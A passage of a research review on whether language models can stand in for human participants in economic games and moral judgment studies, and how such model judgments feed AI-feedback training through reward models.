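# Language models as simulated participants for moral and economic preference data

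## What simulated participants are and how AI feedback trains a model

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher prompts to answer a study as a human subject would. The researcher describes a person, a situation and a list of possible answers, then records the model's answer. Repeating this many times produces a dataset like one from a survey or a laboratory experiment. Researchers also call simulated participants synthetic participants, silicon samples or *Homo silicus*. Companies that develop language models use model answers for training, which requires very large numbers of judgments about which of two replies is better. Another model now makes some of those judgments instead of paid people. The two practices overlap on economic and moral questions, because a model that answers such questions as people do looks like a cheap replacement for them.

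Researchers developed the idea within about a year. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) proposed the "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the behaviour of a whole sample of subjects, rather than hold one convincing conversation as in Turing's original test. A month later, in *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the background details of real survey respondents and called the method silicon sampling. In 2023 the economist John Horton suggested treating a language model as economists treat *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of their theories, by giving it money, preferences and information and seeing what it does. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) later rebuilt that work with newer models in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. Dillion, Tandon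 and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to moral psychology in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*

A large literature followed. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that the paper by Argyle and colleagues alone had more than 1,300 citations by 2025. Findings across the literature are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies in which some simulations matched people well and others distorted particular groups or made errors across cultures.

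### From text to an answer

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model given "Can you come" might assign a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas". Given "Can you eat", it would instead rate "bananas" as more likely than "home". To write, the model draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

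The training text is full of people who haggle, complain about prices and explain why they turned down a job, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up regularities in how people do these things, even though the training procedure isn't specifically about people. Horton and colleagues add that the model can also learn from published social science, most of which is in the training text, almost certainly including reports of the experiments that researchers later run on the model. Economists have long objected that what people say is weak evidence of what they do, and the model is trained on what people say. Horton and colleagues reply that much of the text shows people reasoning about what to do, or recording what they bought. That seems a fair answer for prices and purchases, but probably a weaker one for conduct that people would rather not write down.

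After this first stage, a model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to follow instructions. Developers show the model examples of good human-written replies (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning to push it towards replies that raters like. Simulation depends on this stage because a post-trained model treats "You are a socialist" as an instruction and answers accordingly.

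Post-training can also make a model worse at simulating participants, because developers want truthful answers and experimental subjects are often wrong. When Aher and colleagues had recent models simulate ordinary people guessing at obscure quantities, most of the simulated people put the melting point of aluminium at exactly 660 degrees centigrade. Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused this. They also note that a model that showed no gender differences could not reproduce the ones psychologists have observed in people.

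### What a prompt contains

Most prompts for a simulated participant have a persona, a scenario and a set of answer options. For a bargaining experiment, a complete one could read:

> You are a 52-year-old bus driver from Ohio, and you care a good deal about fairness. You are taking part in an experiment with a stranger. The stranger has received $10 and must divide it between the two of you. He wants to keep $8 and give you $2. If you accept, you each get those amounts. If you reject, neither of you gets anything. Reply with one word, "accept" or "reject".

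The first sentence of the prompt gives the persona, and researchers differ greatly in how much detail they include. Aher and colleagues used only a title and a surname, in a thousand combinations balanced by gender and racial group. Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory for each real survey respondent, giving their ideology, party, race, sex, income and age. In some experiments, Horton and colleagues gave only a motive, such as "You only care about fairness between players". The most detailed persona is the digital twin. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prompt that contains one person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information, so that the model predicts that individual's responses.

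*Answering the persona, not the person* reports that adding a single detail, a country label, to simulations of the European Social Survey raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52.

Personas also address a sampling problem. The people who write on the internet are not representative of any electorate, so a model with no persona produces answers from an unknown and unbalanced mixture of people. In silicon sampling, the researcher draws backstories from a representative survey, runs the model once for each, and adds up the answers. The survey determines how many young conservatives or elderly liberals the sample contains, and the model only has to predict how a person with each backstory would answer. Representative backstories do not correct errors in those predictions.

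For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a setting called temperature controls how the software picks among them. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable answer, so every run gives the same result. At temperature one, it picks answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, so if "reject" has a probability of 0.7, about 70 runs in 100 will give "reject". Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal, so less likely answers come up more often.

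In their study of price rises, Horton and colleagues ran the model at temperature one and collected 100 answers for each of 24 combinations of political persona and price, 2,400 in all. When the options were fixed, Aher and colleagues instead read the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly from the model, which gives the proportions that repeated sampling would approach. They also reworded their prompts until nearly all the probability fell on the permitted answers. They did this before looking at any outcome, which matters because a researcher who rewords a prompt after seeing the outcome can easily steer it towards the result that the textbook predicts.

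Running a model a hundred times with the same description of a bus driver gives a hundred draws from one model's probabilities for that description. A researcher has to compare these answers with people's to learn whether they vary as the answers of a hundred real bus drivers would. Dillion and colleagues go further and hold that a given model can act as only a single participant.

### The games and a vignette

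Economic games are experiments in which people's choices determine how much money they and others receive. Researchers like them for simulation because the rules fit into a few sentences, the answer is a number or a single word, and decades of human results exist for comparison. In each of the four games below, a purely selfish player's choice is easy to work out, and many people choose differently.

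In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 129 papers found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% kept everything, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away. Some researchers instead have the dictator choose between two fixed divisions. In a game that Charness and Rabin published in 2002, the dictator could take 600 and leave the other player 400, or take 300 and leave 700. Both a selfish dictator and one who wants to keep the gap between the players small would pick the first division, so researchers need several such games to tell motives apart.

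In the ultimatum game, as in the bus driver's prompt, a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a selfish proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers, with fewer rejections when the offered share or the total sum was larger. The 16% figure doesn't show how often people reject low offers, because most proposers don't make them.

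In the trust game, the first player may send any part of a sum of money to the second. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects selfishness sends nothing. In laboratory experiments, many people send a substantial part of the sum, and many recipients return some money, though not always enough to repay the sender.

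In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A sizeable share of people cooperate even in a single round with a stranger.

Moral vignettes ask for a judgment, without payoffs. In a well-known example from the 1980s, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked residents of Toronto and Vancouver about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a big storm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair, and the rest called it acceptable or completely fair. The vignettes that Dillion and colleagues collected are closer to everyday morality. They describe people who yell at a server, steal a parking space or save someone from an oncoming car, and participants rate each act on a scale from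 very immoral to very moral.

Unlike a human player, a simulated participant loses no money by giving away $3 in a dictator game, so in this respect a simulated game is closer to a vignette about a game.

### How judgments train a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the hardware store did anything wrong. The developer has the model write two replies, and a paid rater reads both and marks the better one. The question, the two replies and the rater's choice together make one item of preference data. (Some developers ask for a mark out of ten instead.)

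Raters cannot read every reply that a model writes during training, so the developer uses their preference data to train a separate model, the reward model. Given a question and a reply, the reward model produces a single number that estimates how much the raters would have liked the reply. The developer then uses this score in reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and over many rounds the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

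AI feedback uses the same training process as human feedback, but a language model replaces the human rater. This judge model compares two replies, usually using written criteria, and its choice goes into the preference data. In some set-ups, the judge's score serves directly as the reward. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022.

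Errors affect the training data differently when a judge model replaces human raters. A tired rater who marks the wrong reply spoils one record, and other raters' choices partly cancel the error. A judge model with a slight bias towards, say, more generous answers is likely to repeat that bias across a great many records. The reward model cannot distinguish this bias from a real human preference, so reinforcement learning pushes the trained model towards it.

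### Predicting people and supplying verdicts

A simulated participant's answer is a prediction of how people would answer, so human data can show it to be wrong. Argyle and colleagues set out four conditions for what they call algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones. They should be able to infer the model's assigned backstory from its answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. The links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in comparable human data. None of these conditions concerns whether an answer is good. Survey researchers don't need the answers to be good, because a faithful simulation of a prejudiced population will include prejudiced answers.

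A judge model's verdict becomes part of the training target, which can call for different behaviour from simulating participants. In the snow shovel example, a good simulation of the people in Toronto and Vancouver would rate the price rise unfair in roughly 82 runs out of 100 and acceptable in the rest. If the same model supplied training labels, it would sometimes reward and sometimes penalise the same reply. A judge that always returned "unfair" would label replies consistently but misrepresent the population. The developer may also have reasons not to train towards the popular answer.

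Researchers and developers connect simulated participants with AI feedback mainly because of money and time. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed sixteen proposals to replace human participants with models, thirteen of them papers and three commercial products. Fourteen gave speed or scale as a reason, and eight gave cost. Four concerned AI development, where participants label data or rate outputs, and all four were in favour of the replacement. One of these put the price of model labels at about a thirtieth of what workers on a standard online platform charge. Agnew and colleagues found that the proposals repeatedly paired such savings with claims about accuracy, in both survey research and AI development. The pairing makes sense because a cheaper label can replace a person's only if it is close to the one the person would have given.

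A match with human answers becomes the argument for doing without human raters. Hullman and colleagues call this inference "validate-then-simulate" in behavioural science, where researchers show that a model agrees with people in one setting and then use it alone in a related one. Some, for example, have argued that because models match people in trust games, they can stand in for people in the study of trust more broadly. For moral judgments, a developer could cite the correlation of 0.95 that Dillion and colleagues found between a model's ratings and average human ratings of 464 acts.

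A developer who uses such a model to label training data has to assume that its agreement with people extends to questions people haven't been asked, and that a model that rates acts as people do will also choose between two long replies as they would. Hullman and colleagues argue that, even under optimistic conditions, a match in one setting cannot guarantee that there is no systematic bias in the next.

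Agnew and colleagues would still have concerns about replacing human raters with a model even if the model were more accurate. Human raters can withhold their data, object to the task, or report a developer to a regulator or a newspaper. Replacing them saves the developer their wages but also removes those checks.

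## Whether simulated players act like people in economic games

Some researchers find that language models play the dictator and ultimatum games much as people do, while others find that models fail to match people in a game with only ten possible moves. These results conflict mostly because the studies use different prompts and games, and because some compare average choices while others compare the full distribution. Models generally act on a motive if the prompt gives them one. Otherwise, they tend to repeat a single answer, which is often more generous than the human average.

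### A simulated *Homo economicus*

Horton and colleagues (revised February 2026) argue that training makes a language model an implicit model of human behaviour. An economist has to work out mathematically what *Homo economicus* would do with a given budget and preferences, but can find out what a language model would do by running it.

A prompt is also more flexible than an equation. Charness and Rabin described their subjects with a formula that has two free parameters, which set how much a player cares about the other's payoff when ahead and when behind. The formula can't cover a third player. If half the subjects turned out to be friends, an economist would need new assumptions and new estimates to adapt the formula, but would only need to add a sentence to a language model's prompt.

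Horton and colleagues compare simulation to building a toy model. They recommend it for piloting experiments and finding hypotheses, and expect its findings to be confirmed with human data before being treated as firm evidence about people. They also point out that trained social scientists are surprisingly bad at forecasting experimental results, so a simulation could be useful without being very accurate. Horton advises Anthropic on economics, and all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the code for the simulations. Anyone can rerun that code, which offers some protection against bias.

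Horton and colleagues' first experiment uses the snow shovel vignette, in which about 82% of people in the original study objected to a store raising its price to $20. Unlike the original study, theirs varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and the respondent's politics, by giving GPT-4 one of six personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". Simulated socialists and leftists called the increases unfair or very unfair. Conservatives and libertarians were more tolerant, although a few of the conservatives objected to $100. Larger increases generally got worse ratings.

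These results are plausible, but the comparison with people is limited. Only one of the four prices has a human result. The original paper also gives few details about its Canadian respondents, so we don't know what mix of personas should reproduce the 82%. Horton and colleagues guess that the respondents, who lived in cities, leaned left, and their left-leaning personas always called the $20 price unfair. In about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical. Real people who share a political view, such as 100 conservatives, would be unlikely to agree so completely.

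To test whether GPT-4 was repeating what it had read about a famous example, Horton and colleagues translated the vignette into ten languages and had GPT-4 write twenty new versions, such as one about a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday. Half of the new versions were designed to produce different answers. In all of these sets, left-leaning personas rated the increases as no fairer than right-leaning ones did. In the translations, though, the simulated "liberals" answered slightly to the right of the moderates, perhaps because "liberal" means something else in other languages. The size of the increase mattered less than one might expect. Each extra dollar lowered the average rating by between 0.004 and 0.009 points on a four-point scale, so a price of $100 instead of $20 would lower it by less than three quarters of a point.

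Another of their simulations suggests that more capable models reproduce human errors less readily unless instructed to, as with the simulated crowd that knew the melting point of aluminium. The economist Ryan Oprea had asked people what guaranteed amount they valued as much as a set of 100 boxes, some of which held $25. When people receive the contents of one random box, they typically overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones. Oprea found the same pattern when people received the average of all the boxes, which involves no risk, and attributed it to the difficulty of the calculation. In the simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku made similar errors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek more often gave the exact average, and made the human errors most clearly when the prompt told them that they were very bad at maths.

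### Dictator games with and without a motive

Horton and colleagues then ran six of Charness and Rabin's two-option dictator games. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek played every game 100 times, first without a persona and then with each of three personas. One cared only about fairness between the players, one only about the total payoff, and one only about its own payoff.

Without a persona, the models differed from people and from each other. Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish, while the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff. Each model was consistent across runs, whereas people were often divided. In one game, 52% of the human subjects chose 400 for each player and the rest chose an alternative with a larger total. Charness and Rabin's paper was almost certainly in the models' training data, so training on the published results wasn't enough to make the models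 reproduce them.

When given a persona, the models followed its stated motive almost perfectly. The main exceptions came in a game where the dictator can either take 200 and leave the other player 800, or leave both with nothing. A player who cares only about equality should choose nothing for both, but DeepSeek and Llama 3 70B did not, even with the fairness persona. None of Charness and Rabin's human subjects chose it either, so the two models acted more like people in this game by failing to follow the prompt.

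This near-perfect score mostly shows that the model follows instructions. When the persona says that a player cares only about his own payoff, the model just has to compare two numbers to find his choice. The score doesn't show whether the model can predict how many people are selfish, which is what an experimenter would want to learn from a simulated dictator game.

### Mixing personas to match a population

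Horton and colleagues set the proportion of each persona using human data. They use a method from earlier work by Manning and Horton to find the mix of personas that best reproduces what people did.

They first record, for each dictator game, the share of agents with each persona that chose the first option. Call these shares E for the agents who want the largest total, F for the fair ones and S for the selfish ones, and call the share of human subjects who chose the same option H. The method then looks for three weights, e, f and s, that minimise

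> the sum over the six games of (eE + fF + sS − H)²

where no weight may be negative and the three must add up to 1. This is ordinary least squares with limits on the weights. For GPT-4o, the best recipe was 37% total-maximisers, 10% fair agents and 53% selfish ones.

In the game with the 200 and the 800, for example, selfish and total-maximising agents both take the 200, so E and S are 1, while F is 0. The mixture therefore predicts 0.37 + 0.53 = 0.90. Every human subject took the 200, so H is 1, and the game adds (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01 to the sum.

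For the other three models, the best weight on fairness was exactly zero, and the selfish share was between 51% and 56%. The zero weights don't show that people are indifferent to fairness. Horton and colleagues warn against reading the weights as facts about human motives, since nobody knows how a model turns a given prompt into a choice.

Horton and colleagues tested the method on a new set of games, Charness and Rabin's two-stage games. The first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others, and the second player must choose before learning what the first did. For each model, they drew 100 agents at random according to the weights and had each agent play every game five times in both roles. Across the four models, the mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for the same models without personas.

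The error fell by about half on games that played no part in the fitting, but it was still large. If these figures are squared gaps between the share of agents and the share of people choosing an option, as in the fitting step, the mixture typically missed by about 31 percentage points, compared with 43 without personas. Guessing 50% for each of the six original dictator games would have given an error of 0.074. The comparison is only rough because the two-stage games have different human results, but it suggests that the mixture improved the predictions from very bad to mediocre.

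The content of the personas seems to matter. Manning and Horton gave agents hobbies and favourite television shows instead of motives, which did little to improve the fit on either the games used for fitting or new ones.

### A typical answer and a spread of answers

Studies that report a good match with people often compare something different from studies that report a poor one. The most favourable result comes from Mei and colleagues, whose behavioural Turing test appeared in *PNAS* in 2024. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) summarises it in a table of earlier studies, compiled mostly from abstracts. Mei and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the ultimatum, dictator and trust games, among others, and compared them with 88,595 people who had played on MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. They described the chatbots' behaviour as "statistically indistinguishable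 from a random human". Where the models did differ, they tended to cooperate more and show more concern for the other player.

A language model can make choices that each look human without reproducing the variation among people. Suppose a model always gives away half of the money in a dictator game. About 17% of human dictators do the same, so no single choice would seem odd. But 100 runs of the model would poorly represent 100 people, because about 36 of those people would keep everything and the model never does. Comparing averages can also miss this problem. A model that gives 28% every time matches the human average exactly, although hardly any individual gives that amount.

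*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; also in *PNAS*, 2025) compared whole distributions instead, using the 11-20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to do that should ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request therefore indicates how many steps ahead a player is thinking. In the original 2012 experiment, with 108 people, the typical request was 17, which is three steps down from 20.

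Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models between February and April 2024. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Llama 2. All of the advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly asked for 20 or 19. GPT-3.5 spread its requests over the whole range, more widely than people do. Every model's distribution of requests differed significantly from the human one (permutation test, p < 0.001). Larger models did no better, and GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead than GPT-3.5.

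They also changed the rules in ways that have known effects on people. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 can also win the bonus if the other asks for 11. People respond by choosing 19 more often and thinking fewer steps ahead overall. Claude 3 Sonnet also moved towards 19, but for Sonnet this meant thinking more steps ahead. GPT-3.5 switched to 12, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their choices. This is probably a bigger problem for simulation than the original mismatch, because experimenters usually want to know how behavior changes when the rules do. A model with the wrong baseline could still be useful for that if its choices shifted the way people's do.

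Gao and colleagues tried several ways to bring the models' answers closer to people's. Asking the models to reason step by step or telling them to take a deep breath made little difference to the largest ones. Giving them examples of human answers brought the distributions slightly closer. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained on a large collection of human experiments, also failed to reproduce the human pattern. Only GPT-4o succeeded, after extra training on human results from the same game, and Gao and colleagues believe it was simply copying those results.

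They chose the game partly because it is obscure. The models could recite the instructions of famous games that measure the same kind of reasoning, but not of this one, so earlier successes may have depended partly on memory. All eight models are old as of 2026. Newer ones can surely think more than one step ahead, but that wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for people, because a model can also miss the human answer by thinking too much. Teo's table includes a 2025 study of the beauty contest, a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models in that study were systematically more sophisticated than the original human participants.

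### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's play as much as a different motive would change a person's. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) measured this in a dictator game where the player could choose any split. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times. They then varied the amount of money, the unit, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message), with eight settings for each. The eight models were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

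Most of the models centred on an even split in every setting, which is considerably more generous than people, who give away 28% on average. When these models didn't split the money evenly, they usually gave away more than half. Only Qwen leaned noticeably towards keeping the money.

Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect, but the long prompt that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini, clearly more generous. Gemini was also more generous when the instructions called the unit "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people become less generous as the stakes rise. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split when the amount or unit changed.

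Each model in the study classified its own free-text answers and nobody else checked the classifications, so a model that misread its answers would distort its results. But classification errors seem unlikely to explain the difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", and other researchers have found the same instability. When Gao and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to play as a human or as a rational player, its answers became less varied and moved to depths of reasoning that people rarely show. Switching the instructions from English to Chinese made GPT-4 reason fewer steps ahead and made GPT-3.5's answers cluster more in the middle of the range.

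Outside the games, Horton and colleagues simulated hiring with 43 models. A minimum wage led the simulated employers to choose more experienced dishwashers, as it had led real employers to choose more experienced workers in an online labour market. The simulated effect was about one month of extra experience, or about three months when the prompt also mentioned that the usual wage was $12 an hour. A researcher who had tried only one of the prompts wouldn't have known that the wording changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

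People also respond to wording, so some sensitivity to it may be acceptable in a model. A person might well treat litres of water, one of the units Einwiller and colleagues used, differently from dollars. But a model's reactions don't track people's, so a researcher can't allow for the effect of a phrase without first testing it on people, which simulation was supposed to avoid.

### Selfish in one game, generous in another

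The dictator game results suggest that not every model has a stable character that researchers could measure once and correct for. Llama 3 70B seemed selfish when Horton and colleagues made it choose between two fixed divisions, but Einwiller and colleagues found that it often gave away most of the money when it could choose any division. Qwen 2.5 7B was the most selfish dictator in Einwiller and colleagues' study, but it cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026).

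Gao and Raffo compared five small open models (Qwen, Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE) with people who had played 100 rounds of the game. The researchers called the two moves "blue" and "yellow" so that the models wouldn't recognise the game. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partner changed, which makes sense because a stranger is less likely to return the cooperation. The models didn't show a drop this large. Gemma went from 93% to 88%, while Llama and Phi cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

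This evidence is weak because it comes from a high-school project with apparently one 100-round run per condition and no significance tests. The prompt also told the model that it was a human of limited ability and that it should choose only to maximise its points. However, other results support the same conclusion. In Teo's table, GPT-3.5 cooperates 65% of the time in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people.

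Pure coordination seems to be harder for models than cooperation. In Battle of the Sexes, two players both want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, so a good pair might take turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 195 people played ten rounds of this game and ten of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4. Half of the design tested a remedy in which GPT-4 predicted the other player's move before choosing its own. According to Teo, the study found overall that models do particularly well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination.

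Studies disagree most sharply about the ultimatum game. Aher and colleagues ran it on a range of OpenAI models and report a successful replication. Larger models behaved more like people than smaller ones did, and the largest accepted and rejected offers in line with earlier human studies. Its answers also varied with the players' gender, which Aher and colleagues call a "chivalry effect". They wrote new materials for their other three experiments but not for this one, so the models may have seen very similar results in training.

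*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) found that newer models matched human play much less closely. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro divided 100 coins worth ten cents each. As responders without a persona, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more willing to accept as the offer rises. As proposers, GPT-4o offered around 40 coins, Gemini almost always exactly 40, and Claude most often 50.

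Part of this disagreement may come from a software setting. If a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.6 for some low offer, Aher and colleagues, who read the probabilities directly, record an acceptance rate of 60%. Kitadai and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which always selects the most probable answer, so the same model would accept that offer every time. The acceptance rate then jumps from 0% to 100% as offers increase, rather than rising gradually as it does in people. The two studies also used different models, so the setting can't be the whole explanation, but a technical choice like this can decide whether a simulation appears to work.

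Kitadai and colleagues then gave each of 1,000 agents the profile of a real person from an American survey that measured 21 economic traits, including altruism, patience and dislike of inequality. They also tried a shorter profile with only six of the traits. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human distributions in each case, which measures how far the simulated answers would have to shift to match the human distribution. A smaller distance means a closer match, but the proposer figures can't be compared with the responder figures.

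| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

The personas reduced responders' error by more than half for every model, but reduced proposers' error by only 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that this is because responders only have to react to an offer, and traits such as dislike of inequality directly affect that reaction. Proposers have to guess how someone else will react, and they suggest that knowing the proposer's own traits helps less with this. Gemini did better with six traits than with 21, possibly because it took the long list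 too literally.

Almost any set of varied personas would probably have produced some of the improvement. At temperature zero, 1,000 runs of the same prompt give nearly the same answer, so the version without personas was unlikely to match the spread of human choices.

Teo proposes a general explanation for mismatches of this kind. He treats a human choice as the choice that standard game theory recommends plus a correction, δ, which arises because people can't do the full calculation and fall back on habits and rules of thumb. Language models were trained on worked solutions to famous games, so he argues that they retrieve the textbook answer and their δ is zero. He concludes that prompt engineering cannot close the gap, and that simulation is reliable only where the human δ is small.

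Teo's explanation fits the beauty contest and responders who accept almost any offer above 20 coins. It doesn't fit the dictator game or the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answers are to give nothing and to defect. Models that split the money evenly and cooperate 65% of the time are further from the textbook than people are, as Teo's own table shows. The large effect of personas on responders also counts against his claim about prompts. He lists four tests that could separate a human δ from a model's, but hasn't run them.

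A simpler reading is that models without a persona tend towards both the correct answer and the nice one, and the game determines which tendency shows. In games that involve a calculation, such as the beauty contest, a capable model gets it right more often than people do. It behaves as a polite assistant would when the only question is how to treat another player. Post-training rewards both truthfulness and helpfulness, so it would plausibly produce these tendencies, although none of these studies compared models before and after post-training.

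### Describing each player with a few numbers

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tries to match human behavior by combining motives in different strengths. It describes each simulated player with a short list of scores. For example, a prompt might set altruism at 2 out of 5 and risk aversion at 4 out of 5, which is written as the type vector (2, 4). The paper uses five traits: altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. With five levels each, that gives 3,125 possible players.

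Their human data are 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people from more than 35 countries, covering ten roles in eight games, including the dictator, ultimatum and beauty contest games. The data come from MobLab, the platform that Mei and colleagues also used. Most of the players were students in classrooms, and many played for no money. Three of the five authors have a stake in MobLab or run it, and Manning, who also worked on the *Homo silicus* paper, has a stake in Expected Parrot.

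Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 generally chose only one or two points in each game and did not reproduce the variety of human play. For each game, Jackson and colleagues then searched for the blend of types that came closest to the human distribution. Using risk aversion alone brought the simulated choices substantially closer to human choices in every game. Adding strategic sophistication and trust made the two distributions largely overlap in most games, and further traits helped little. For several individual roles, a simulation using two well-chosen traits matched the full human data about as closely as a random sample of 1,000 people would.

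This doesn't solve the problem, because the search used the human answers. If the simulated players cover every choice that people make, some blend of them will match the human distribution, and the search can find it even if the model has no information about how common each type of person is. Like the recipe of Horton and colleagues, this method gets the choice that goes with each motive from the model and the number of people with that motive from the human data.

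Jackson and colleagues also ran a harder test that avoids this problem. They took people who had played at least five roles, found the single type that best matched each person's choices in all but one of the games, and used it to predict that person's choice in the remaining game. As a benchmark, they trained a conventional statistical model on other people's choices in the game being predicted. The types' average error was 1.11 times the benchmark's, compared with 1.43 times for using a randomly chosen person's move as the prediction and 1.73 times for a blind guess. The 1.11 figure is somewhat too favorable because they picked the best set of traits for each game after seeing the results. Even so, this is probably the strongest evidence in the literature on games that a prompted model can capture something about a person that holds from one game to another.

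Simulating people with type vectors works better for some people than for others. For 448 of the 1,734 people with enough data, even the type that best fit their actual choices was off by more than 10% on average. GPT-4.1 with no type vector came within 10% for only 30 people.

Jackson and colleagues also tested traits unrelated to money, such as a liking for the colour orange or the amount of milk a person takes in coffee. A single such trait still improved the match with individuals substantially, because changing its level varied the model's choices and gave the search more of them to pick from. Adding more irrelevant traits helped little, and with two or more traits, the economic ones did better than both the irrelevant ones and the standard traits of personality psychology. A researcher who reports that personas improved a simulation should therefore also report how much a meaningless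 persona improves it, a comparison that Kitadai and colleagues didn't include.

The study is also one of the few in this report to include models from 2026. Jackson and colleagues repeated part of the exercise with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, raising one trait at a time and recording how play changed in each role. The newer models responded much as GPT-4.1 had, with correlations between their changes and its changes of 0.83 to 0.88. Raising altruism increased giving in every model, and raising strategic sophistication lowered guesses in the beauty contest. This comparison did not include people, so it doesn't show whether the newer models play any more like a human sample when given no persona.

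For AI feedback, how models play without a persona may matter most. A judge model usually has no assigned motive, like the models that split the money evenly in the dictator game. If its verdicts on money lean the same way, a developer who treats them as the average person's view would be training on a more generous standard than most people apply when they divide money themselves. However, a judge model gives opinions rather than dividing money, and what people call fair can differ from how they divide it.

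## Whether models give human moral judgments

Language models rank everyday acts from worst to best in nearly the same order as people do. They match people less well on how good or bad they rate each act, on dilemmas where every option has a drawback, and on why someone acted. Studies that measure only the ranking therefore reach much more favourable conclusions than studies that examine the size of the ratings or the motives behind an act.

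### The correlation of 0.95

The case that models give human moral judgments began in 2023, when Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's moral ratings of 464 acts from five published papers. Before the test, they showed the model 16 other acts, presumably with the human ratings, which would have indicated how people use the scale. GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi, a model built for moral judgment. Older models had reached 0.79 on the easier task of predicting whether people call an act immoral.

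Dillion and colleagues also checked that the model hadn't simply memorised the acts. Their check didn't show whether it would still agree with people if a few changed words gave an act a different meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested this by rewording some of the same scenarios.

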